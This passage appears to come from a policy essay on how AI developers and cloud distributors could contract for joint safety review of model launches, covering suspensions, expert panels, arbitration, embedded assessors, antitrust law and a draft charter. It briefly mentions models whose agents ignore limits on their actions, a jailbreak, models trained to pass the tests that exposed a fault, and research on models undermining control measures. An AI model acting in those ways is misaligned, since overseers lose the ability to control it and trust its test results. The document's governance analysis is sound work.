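Companies may also come to accept short suspensions as routine. The contract can prevent this by making suspensions count towards termination. For example, three suspensions for serious breaches within a year could give the other company the right to end the contract for cause. This would avoid much of the argument Amgen and Novartis had about whether a single breach was serious enough, although the companies could still disagree about each suspension.

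The conditions for lifting a suspension matter as much as the power to impose one. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily fix the fault. The model should therefore have to pass tests the developer has not seen, preferably written by the distributor or an outsider. If it still fails after an agreed period, such as 60 days, either company could end the licence for that model on safety grounds without ending the rest of the partnership.

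Some users will need exceptions to a suspension. Suddenly withdrawing a model from a hospital that has no safe substitute could be more dangerous than the fault that prompted the suspension. If the fault is that the model's agents ignore limits on what they may do, the companies can switch off its tools and let the hospital keep using it to summarise notes, with closer monitoring. The committee should agree on these exceptions before launch, when it has time to ask the hospital what would happen if the model stopped.

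## Experts, arbitrators and standing panels

When a committee puts a model on hold or suspends it, the two companies may still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. If their senior executives can't settle the question, the contract can send it to someone outside both companies. Outsiders have nothing to gain from the launch, but they know less about the model and need time to learn about it.

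### Five forms of outside decision

A mediator helps the companies negotiate but does not decide the dispute. In expert determination, a specialist gives a binding answer to a technical question. An arbitrator acts as a private judge and makes an award that courts will enforce. In final-offer arbitration, each company submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. A standing dispute panel has one to three independent members whom the companies appoint when they sign the contract, so they already know the project when a dispute arises.

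| | Suitable questions | Typical time | Grounds for challenge | Use in drug alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Anything the companies could agree on | Weeks to arrange, then a day or two of talks | None needed, since nobody has to settle | A step before arbitration |
| Expert determination | One technical or accounting question | One to three months | Usually fraud, obvious error or answering the wrong question | Royalty calculations, sometimes milestones |
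| Arbitration | Breach, termination and payment | One to three years | Narrow ones, such as bias or exceeding authority | A common last step |
| Final-offer arbitration | A price or another number | A few months | As for arbitration | Prices and royalty rates |
| Standing panel | Technical disputes that keep recurring | 60 to 90 days | Arbitrators can usually hear the dispute afresh | Rare so far |

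The times for standing panels come from *Stand and Deliver*, the law firm Foley Hoag's guide to life sciences disputes. It explains that some panels only make recommendations, while others make decisions that both companies must follow under the contract. Even a binding decision is weaker than an arbitrator's award, because courts do not enforce it directly. If a distributor ignores the panel, the developer has to start a second case to prove a breach. A technical gate would help, because the developer could withhold the key until the panel approved the launch.

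Final-offer arbitration suits disputes about numbers, such as how many users should get a model in the first stage of its release. Its supporters expect both sides to make reasonable proposals, because an extreme one is likely to lose. This effect depends on how well the companies can predict the arbitrator's decision.

Suppose the developer wants more users and the distributor wants fewer. Both believe that the arbitrator's preferred number is equally likely to be anywhere between 10,000 and 50,000, and that the arbitrator will choose the closer proposal. If the distributor proposes 10,000 and the developer proposes 50,000, each wins half the time, and the average result is 30,000. If the developer lowers its proposal to 40,000, it wins 62.5% of the time, but the average falls to 28,750. A developer that cares only about the average should therefore stay at 50,000, and by the same reasoning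 the distributor should stay at 10,000. If clear criteria in the contract narrow the arbitrator's likely range to 25,000–35,000, the best proposals become 25,000 and 35,000. The criteria produce most of the moderation, and the companies could also give them to an ordinary arbitrator.

### How long outsiders take

Foley Hoag's main example of a slow dispute is *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors*. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a medical robotics company, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if its products reached certain milestones. Auris's former shareholders sued in October 2020. The trial lasted ten days and involved more than 30 witnesses and 1.5 million documents, and Delaware's Supreme Court decided the case in January 2026. A disagreement over whether a product met an agreed standard is close to what an AI committee would face, although this one arose from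 an acquisition. Foley Hoag also has reason to choose a slow case, because it sells advice on faster methods.

Disputes over joint committees are harder to find because arbitration is usually private. One public case involved Genentech and Biogen Idec, which sold the cancer drug Rituxan together. Biogen Idec began arbitration in 2006, alleging that Genentech had denied its contractual right to a say in strategic decisions about newer drugs. The arbitrators held their hearing in 2008. An AI model in dispute for that long would probably be obsolete by the time of the hearing.

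Standing panels have a better record in construction. Foley Hoag cites a 2018 study of 512 panel decisions from more than 230 projects, in which the parties took only 6% to arbitration. This is good evidence that panels end disputes, but weaker evidence that they decide them correctly, since a builder may accept a wrong payment decision if fighting it would cost more. If a panel wrongly clears a dangerous model, the harm falls on users, who have no right to challenge the decision.

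Even a 60- to 90-day wait for the panel is too long for most AI launches. If delay costs a developer $5 million a day, that wait would cost $300 million to $450 million.

An AI panel could work faster if each member had already signed a confidentiality agreement and had an account on the test system and a named substitute. A Foley Hoag guide describes one arbitration in which the companies agreed to send every dispute about their project to the same arbitrators, who made four awards in less than a year. The tribunal's chair co-wrote the guide, so the example isn't independent, but it shows that outsiders can keep up with a project when they don't have to learn about it from scratch for each dispute. A panel that had followed a model through testing could probably answer a narrow technical question within ten days.

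### Questions an expert can answer

Foley Hoag observes that drug committees "routinely deadlock on the most consequential questions". Spranger and Close (2023), in *The best biotech collaborations are prepared for the worst*, say one reason is that partners tolerate risk differently. A large drug company may think a safety problem is insurmountable, while its smaller partner thinks it is minor. Spranger and Close recommend agreeing on measurable criteria in advance, such as the minimum safety data needed before human trials or the highest acceptable dose. An expert can then check the data against the criteria without deciding whose attitude to risk is better.

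An expert can settle whether a model crossed the agreed threshold if the contract defines the test precisely. Suppose the threshold is breaking into a test network without human help. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will probably fail if it gets one try, but if it gets ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The contract must therefore set the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how much effort testers should put into prompting it. Otherwise the expert may have to choose these details, and that choice will largely determine the result.

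An expert could also have narrowed the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak by spending a few days repeating Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Amazon and Anthropic would then have been arguing from the same facts, though the result would not have settled how serious the jailbreak was.

An expert who can estimate a model's remaining risk has no special authority to decide whether the model's benefits justify it. Two equally good experts could agree that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out a damaging attack and still disagree about whether to launch it. In drug development, a regulator with a public mandate decides whether the benefits justify the risk. If an AI contract leaves that decision to a single expert, the companies are mostly choosing a tolerance for risk when they choose the expert.

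A better contract would end the hold if the expert finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, and require both companies to agree to the launch if it has. The expert should also determine whether the objecting company has found a serious danger that the agreed tests do not measure and that another tester can reproduce. Otherwise a model with a new kind of fault could go on sale because it passed every test written two years earlier.

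### The model while the dispute runs

The interim rule, which determines whether people can use the model during a dispute, can matter more than the final decision. If arbitration takes two years, the side favored by the interim rule has effectively won, whether that is the company that wanted to release the model or the party that objected.

If an unreleased or suspended model could do serious damage, the safest interim rule is to keep it that way. Users of a suspended model can move to an earlier approved version, and any new safeguard stays in place.

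The cost of this caution depends on how quickly the outsider decides. In the earlier example with two reviewers, about one in five disputed releases was dangerous. If delay costs $5 million a day, a ten-day hold on a safe model costs $50 million. The hold is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than $200 million of harm during the dispute (0.8 × $50 million = 0.2 × $200 million). If the decision takes 90 days, that threshold rises to $1.8 billion. Paying experts to be available at short notice will therefore probably cost much less than the delays it prevents.

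The contract should also cover what happens if the expert misses the deadline. A substitute could take over, and the hold could continue for a few more days. If the developer caused the delay by withholding the model or its test results, the hold should last until it provides them. If the distributor caused the delay, it should pay for the lost time.

Many arbitration rules offer an emergency arbitrator, who can make temporary orders before the main arbitrators are in place. The arbitration institution appoints this person within a day or two. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the order normally comes within 15 days of the emergency arbitrator receiving the file. This is fast by legal standards, but a model can be launched and withdrawn sooner, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within three days.

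Microsoft used this procedure against Yahoo in 2013. Their alliance required Yahoo to move its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system, but Yahoo paused its plans to do so. Microsoft went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered Yahoo to continue. A federal judge in New York confirmed the order that October, only a few weeks after the process began.

An emergency arbitrator can therefore be effective, but the case also shows a danger for safety reviews. Yahoo wanted to wait and the arbitrator made it go ahead, which is a natural way to enforce a commercial contract. A developer with an agreed launch date could ask for a similar order against a cautious distributor. The contract should let an emergency arbitrator order a hold, the preservation of records or access to the model, but not order a release.

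### The panel on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI included a form of expert determination in their contract. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any OpenAI declaration that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end at AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

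The announcement did not define AGI, name the experts or give them a deadline. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could have checked such a figure, but profit measures commercial success, and a model can be very capable or very dangerous without earning much.

An undefined threshold is hard to apply, and this one was harder because OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. If an extra year of revenue sharing were worth $5 billion, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of winning would be worth $50 million, enough to justify heavy spending on lawyers and scientific witnesses. Each company would also have had a strong incentive to fight over who sat on the panel, since experts' views on AGI are often public and differ widely.

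The panel could also only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely to escape its payments. In a safety review, a developer has the opposite incentive, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could delay its launch. A safety contract should therefore let either company ask the expert for a finding, and let the expert start an examination when monitoring data suggest one is needed.

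Microsoft and OpenAI removed the main source of conflict in April 2026, when they agreed that the revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the panel, which may still formally exist because of the research rights. There is no public sign that the panel ever considered a declaration.

The companies solved their problem by replacing the threshold with a date and a cap, without agreeing on what AGI is. This was sensible for payments but would not work for safety, because the danger depends on what a model can do, whatever the date. A safety contract can instead limit how much money is at stake in each finding. Crossing a threshold should lead to more tests and a short hold, without changing the licence or the revenue share.

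### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI began a programme of embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal models and records. This comes closer to what a review panel would need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols on access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they do not review whether a particular model should go on sale.

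Access is the most contested part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its terms fall short of this. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected safety tests, and many records of past training and test runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

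Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work.

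By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. Whoever is right, the companies had started a four-month project without agreeing on its scope. Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

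OpenAI resolves such disputes internally. The assessor, Transluce, first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is better than an appeal to managers alone, because the committee can halt a release. But the process doesn't include distributors or outside arbitrators, and Transluce cannot delay a model while the committee considers a complaint.

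To address conflicts of interest, the protocols provide for disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but a developer could also use this approval power to keep out a critic.

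Goodfire's position is more awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The assessments may well improve OpenAI's models, but a distributor could hardly accept Goodfire as a neutral judge in a dispute with OpenAI.

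Assessors face limits on what they can publish and when. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Such a delay is sensible for a fault that attackers could exploit. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from asking for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce and Apollo may both disclose how these limits affected their conclusions.

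Confidentiality limits can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

### Using assessors in a joint review

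Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also a good argument for using assessors in joint reviews. A developer will not want to show its most sensitive test results to a distributor with rival models, but an assessor whom both companies trust could see everything and tell the distributor only whether the model had crossed the threshold. Transluce's pilot is similar in that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, while the public will get a version that may be redacted at OpenAI's request.

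The current assessors could not do this job unless their terms changed. OpenAI chose them and controls what they see, and Microsoft and Amazon have no published role. The assessors also examine only OpenAI's side of a deployment. A joint expert would need to test the distributor's filters and monitoring too, since a model that is safe behind one company's filters may be unsafe behind another's. The developer and the distributor should appoint the expert together and pay from a shared fund, and neither should be able to end the appointment alone during a review.

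Six weeks is too long to delay most launches, but an assessor who follows a model throughout training could finish much of the work before anyone proposes a release. Having more than one organisation available would also help. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has useful experience but also holds confidential information from two competitors.

The largest gap is that no one has to act when an assessor finds a problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. A joint review contract can fix this by having the expert's answer determine whether a hold ends or is extended.

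The contract also needs a consequence for refusing access. Under the present terms, an assessor who cannot see a file can say so in a report, perhaps months later. The contract could instead list the models and records the expert must receive, and treat the threshold as crossed if the developer withholds any of them. The developer could still withhold them, but would then need the distributor's agreement to launch.

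## Competition law and AI regulation

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude and also develop AI models that compete with it. Through a review committee, such a distributor would learn what a rival is about to launch and gain some power over the date. If the distributor learned in March that a strong coding model was due in June, it could cut its own prices or release a competing model first. The two companies could also avoid competing over the summer by agreeing that neither will launch anything before the autumn and citing safety as the reason.

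Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists to stop deals like that. It allows a genuine safety review, but the companies have to design the committee so that a court can tell the review from such a deal.

### How courts judge a restraint

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, without looking at the reasons for them or their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

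A restraint usually gets this gentler treatment if it is ancillary to a legitimate joint project, meaning subordinate to it and reasonably necessary for it. A baker who sells her shop can promise not to open another across the street for two years, because the buyer is paying for customers who might otherwise follow her. A promise never to bake again would go too far. Similarly, a distributor can defend a ten-day hold needed to test a model before selling it, but would struggle to defend one that continues after testing ends.

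Safety alone is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because competitors may not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Two AI companies would face the same problem if they argued that slower competition makes models safer. They have a better argument if the review lets the distributor sell a model it would otherwise have refused, since that gives customers more choice.

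In the European Union, a restraint falls outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements if it is objectively necessary for a legitimate project and proportionate to it. Otherwise, the companies must show that the agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. EU courts have sometimes accepted aims other than competition, as in *Wouters* (2002), when they let the Dutch bar stop lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. But they do not accept such aims as grounds for allowing agreements whose object is to restrict competition, such as a plain agreement to delay products.

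The EU also automatically exempts many supply agreements if neither company has more than 30% of its market. The exemption can apply even when the supplier competes with its distributor for customers, but not when the distributor makes rival products. Most deals between large AI developers and the big clouds will therefore need an individual assessment.

American companies have had less official guidance on cooperating with competitors since late 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this when it asked for advice specifically on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July 2026. The research group ICLE wants them to restore the old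 safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. That would help smaller developers, but the largest partnerships could easily exceed the limit.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress. The leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed it that day. The subscribers allege that the essay and endorsements created an illegal agreement, and that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

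The subscribers argue that people pay for a stream of improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly. They do not claim that prices rose, and they concede that the effect has not yet reached any product. Publicly agreeing that an idea is good is also much weaker than promising to act on it, so the working group's discussions may matter more than the executives' posts. The court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

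*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. OpenAI did so that month when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

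The request responds to a real problem, even if a waiver is the wrong answer. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case may deter developers from clearly beneficial joint testing. An article in Lawfare suggested that the agencies could reduce that fear without new legislation by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

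In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one.

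Several panellists recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A developer and a distributor could request one before setting up their committee, but the letter would not stop subscribers from suing. The companies could also notify the government of joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason and limits private claims to actual rather than triple damages. That law probably covers joint testing but not a joint decision about when to launch.

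### A review of one model compared with a pact

A joint review body raises an easier question than the one the experts were answering, which was whether rivals may agree to slow down. Those rivals would be restricting products they each developed independently, and they need one another's promises so that none of them loses customers by slowing down first. A distributor that reviews a licensed model is deciding whether to run and sell a product it could not offer without the developer. The restriction covers one version of one model and ends with the review.

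A review can still become an anticompetitive agreement if the distributor can block a model beyond its own platform. A company may generally choose what to sell, so Microsoft could keep an OpenAI model off Azure without much legal risk. If it could also keep the model off Amazon's Bedrock, it would control what a competing cloud sells. This is another reason to limit the distributor's hold to its own platform and to leave any longer delay elsewhere to the developer's safety committee or an independent expert, since neither gains when a rival cloud loses sales.

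The closest court case so far is *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, in which ChatGPT customers alleged that Microsoft had used an exclusivity clause to limit OpenAI's computing capacity, which kept prices high while Microsoft prepared its own Copilot. The two companies replied that the theory made no economic sense (MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025)). The judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal may reassure distributors somewhat, but a launch veto restricts a rival's output more directly than a supply contract does, and an email linking a hold to Copilot's launch date would be very damaging evidence.

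Distributors that sell several developers' models create another risk. Suppose Amazon told Anthropic that OpenAI would accept a three-month delay if Anthropic did, and then told OpenAI the same about Anthropic. A court could treat this as an agreement between the two developers, even if they never spoke to each other. Each developer should therefore have a separate committee with each distributor. A single committee on which all three cloud providers decided Claude's release date would look much more like a cartel.

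### The usual precautions

Companies that compete and cooperate at the same time have standard ways to keep the two apart. Each has a cost for safety.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who do not work on the distributor's own models | A rival team learning what to copy or when to launch | Some of the best-qualified people cannot take part |
| Data on dangers and safeguards only, without prices or later products | Talk about prices, and guesses about the developer's plans | Reviewers may lack context, such as who will use the model |
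| A competition lawyer at each meeting, and an agenda in advance | Drift from safety into business | Engineers may speak less freely |
| Decisions about one model at a time | A bargain to delay several models together | The committee cannot act on a flaw that several models share |

The last drawback is the most troubling, since a jailbreak often works on more than one developer's model. The distributor can warn each developer separately and let each choose its response. The FTC and the Justice Department took a similar position on cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that exchanging technical details of threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A description of a jailbreak is much more like those technical details than like a price list.

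Launch dates are harder to keep from the reviewers, who need some deadline. The contract can set a fixed testing period without revealing the developer's launch date or marketing plans. The distributor should not reveal its own launch plans either. Exchanging dates would add nothing to the review and could help the two companies avoid competing with each other.

### When influence becomes control

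Regulators already monitor cloud providers' power over AI developers. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud providers had obtained large financial stakes and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and could give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that competitors lack. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. A review committee would give cloud providers another source of sensitive information, which is a good reason to limit the data the committee receives.

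In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Under British law, a move from material influence over a company's policy to actual control of it can trigger a merger investigation. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. It stressed that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

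A broad safety veto could change that conclusion in a future case. EU merger rules, for instance, treat a veto over a company's business plan or budget as a sign of joint control, but not a veto that only protects a minority investor. A right to block any product for any reason looks like control of the business plan, while a right to pause dangerous models on stated grounds, for a fixed time and on one platform, is much easier to defend.

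### Duties that each company keeps

The EU AI Act and American state laws impose most of their duties on the company that trains the model, which the Act calls a provider. A distributor that puts its own name on a product built with the model becomes the provider of that product, with duties of its own.

| Law | Developer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Usually none for reselling the model unchanged |
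| EU AI Act, rules for products | Supply information that product makers need | For its own products, tell users when they are dealing with AI, and meet stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None, unless it also trains frontier models |

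New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Some duties can move to the distributor. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model may become a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

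The companies can agree by contract on who gathers the evidence and writes the report, but they cannot transfer the developer's legal duty. The developer must meet California's deadline even if a committee is split over whether an attack counts as a critical incident. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A distributor may promise to reimburse the developer for a fine the distributor caused by hiding records, but the regulator will still pursue the developer.

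Some of these deadlines leave little time for a committee. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. This is another reason for a distributor that runs the model to send its first warning within hours.

California also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger. The developer's members on a joint committee would often qualify for this protection, but the distributor's might not. The review contract should give both groups the same right to report such dangers.

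California's definition of deployment is a poor template for the committee's own because it excludes giving an AI model to another company mainly for evaluation. Under that wording, Microsoft could have called its Indian test an evaluation to keep it from counting as deployment.

### Whether joint approval widens liability

Distributors have some reason to worry that reviewing a model will make them responsible for it. In many American states, a company that takes on a safety task for another must do it with reasonable care, and people hurt when it does not may sue. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against a trade association after a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association had never handled the blood, but blood banks relied on its standards for screening.

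Joint approval can also make the two companies look like partners in a single business. If they share profits and control, a court may hold each responsible for the other's negligence. A clause denying that they are partners helps, but judges look at how the companies behave. The review body's minutes may prove that the companies took care, or that both knew about the danger and went ahead.

Refusing to review gives the distributor only limited protection. A company that sells a product under its own name can be liable for defects it never looked for. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Someone injured by a defective product can claim full compensation from its maker or, if a component caused the defect, from the component's maker. The companies can divide the compensation between themselves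 afterwards, but a contract between them cannot reduce the victim's claim.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs $500 million, and that without a joint review, a court would make the distributor pay 10% of the cost and the developer pay the rest. The distributor's expected cost is $1 million and the developer's is $9 million. If a joint review halves the chance of an accident but raises the distributor's share to 30%, the total expected cost falls from $10 million to $5 million, but the distributor's rises to $1.5 million. The distributor could therefore rationally refuse a review that makes everyone safer. The developer's expected cost falls to $3.5 million, so it can afford to promise to cover the distributor's extra $500,000. That promise should lapse if the distributor concealed evidence or ignored a hold, since the developer would otherwise be paying for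 the carelessness that the review is meant to prevent.

### Government review before release

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Earlier that month, OpenAI had agreed to follow a presidential order on voluntary review before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

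Voluntary review works only while companies want to cooperate. Amodei argued in June that the order should require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, similarly proposes that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside the developer's own tests and outside assessments. The results would determine which safeguards a model needs and whether it can be released. Microsoft also wants governments to have powers ready in advance to impose further conditions or restrict computing resources.

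The burden would probably fall first on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models and both supply and compete with Microsoft. That is a reason to examine the details, but the proposal is sound. It would give a joint review some of the outside backing that drug partners get from their regulators, and neither company could waive the test to meet a launch date. The joint body would still be needed, because a government laboratory may test the bare model thoroughly without seeing the filters on a distributor's platform or the tools in its products.

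### When the government and the committee disagree

If a government orders a model off the market after the committee has approved it, both companies should comply at once, without another vote. Either company can challenge the order in court while the model is unavailable.

An informal request, like the one about GPT-5.6, needs more judgment. Officials may have classified evidence they cannot share, or they may have political motives. The contract could let such a request trigger a hold of up to ten days, during which the committee asks for evidence and runs its own tests. After that, the ordinary rules for approval should apply. If the government approves customers one by one, every distributor needs the same list, or a customer refused on Azure could sign up on Bedrock.

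A government request does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. A developer and a distributor with rival models should therefore answer the government separately, and never use its request to agree on delaying other products.

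The government may instead clear a model that one company wants to hold. The hold should continue, because the official tests may have covered only a few dangers. But the objecting company should have to explain what the government did not test, or why the official result does not apply to this deployment. An objection that only repeats a question the government has already answered should not delay the launch any further.

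Two governments may also reach opposite conclusions. The companies have to follow each government's orders in its territory, but a ban in one country should prompt the committee to review the model's deployment everywhere.

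## A model charter and how it performs in five cases

Current law leaves most launch decisions to the developer and the distributor, so their contract has to settle how they decide. The charter below is a proposal that no company has adopted. It covers one developer, one distributor and models that could do serious damage. For a weaker model, the charter's rules on notice and incident reports would probably be enough.

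Each clause has a label showing whether the clause rests on studies, common contract practice or argument alone, and ends with the reason for including it. The studies examined drug alliances, biotechnology deals and construction disputes. None of them measured whether an AI release became safer, so even the clauses that rest on studies are partly guesswork. Deadlines are in calendar days.

### The charter

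1. *Triggers (argument).* A technical annex sets a review level for each dangerous ability. Both companies must approve a model above that level before anyone outside the two companies uses it, even in a small test. They must also approve internal tests in which it could reach outside systems, tools that let it do things that are hard to undo, and any weakening of a safeguard. Other changes need five days' notice. If the companies disagree about whether something needs approval, it does. This covers tests like Microsoft's in India.

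2. *Members (contract practice).* Each company appoints one manager and one safety researcher, neither of whom works on a competing model. One named person from each company signs every approval. A company may not remove a member because of a vote, a protection that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recommend for ethics boards. The committee needs people who can commit their employer as well as people who understand the tests.

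3. *The developer's evidence (studies).* The developer supplies a working copy of the model, its test results on dangerous abilities and every known failure of its safeguards. The distributor has ten days to test the model, starting when the copy works. Research on drug alliances suggests that a committee can help partners share sensitive knowledge without losing control of it.

4. *The distributor's evidence (argument).* The distributor supplies the planned product, including its filters and tools, and describes the intended users. Its systems also send the developer a daily count of the outside accounts using each version of the model. A model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

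5. *Release (contract practice).* Each company has one vote, and a release needs both. Members write down their verdicts before discussing them, and the developer sends the key that unlocks the model only after the vote. When a mistake could be very costly, disagreement is a good reason to wait.

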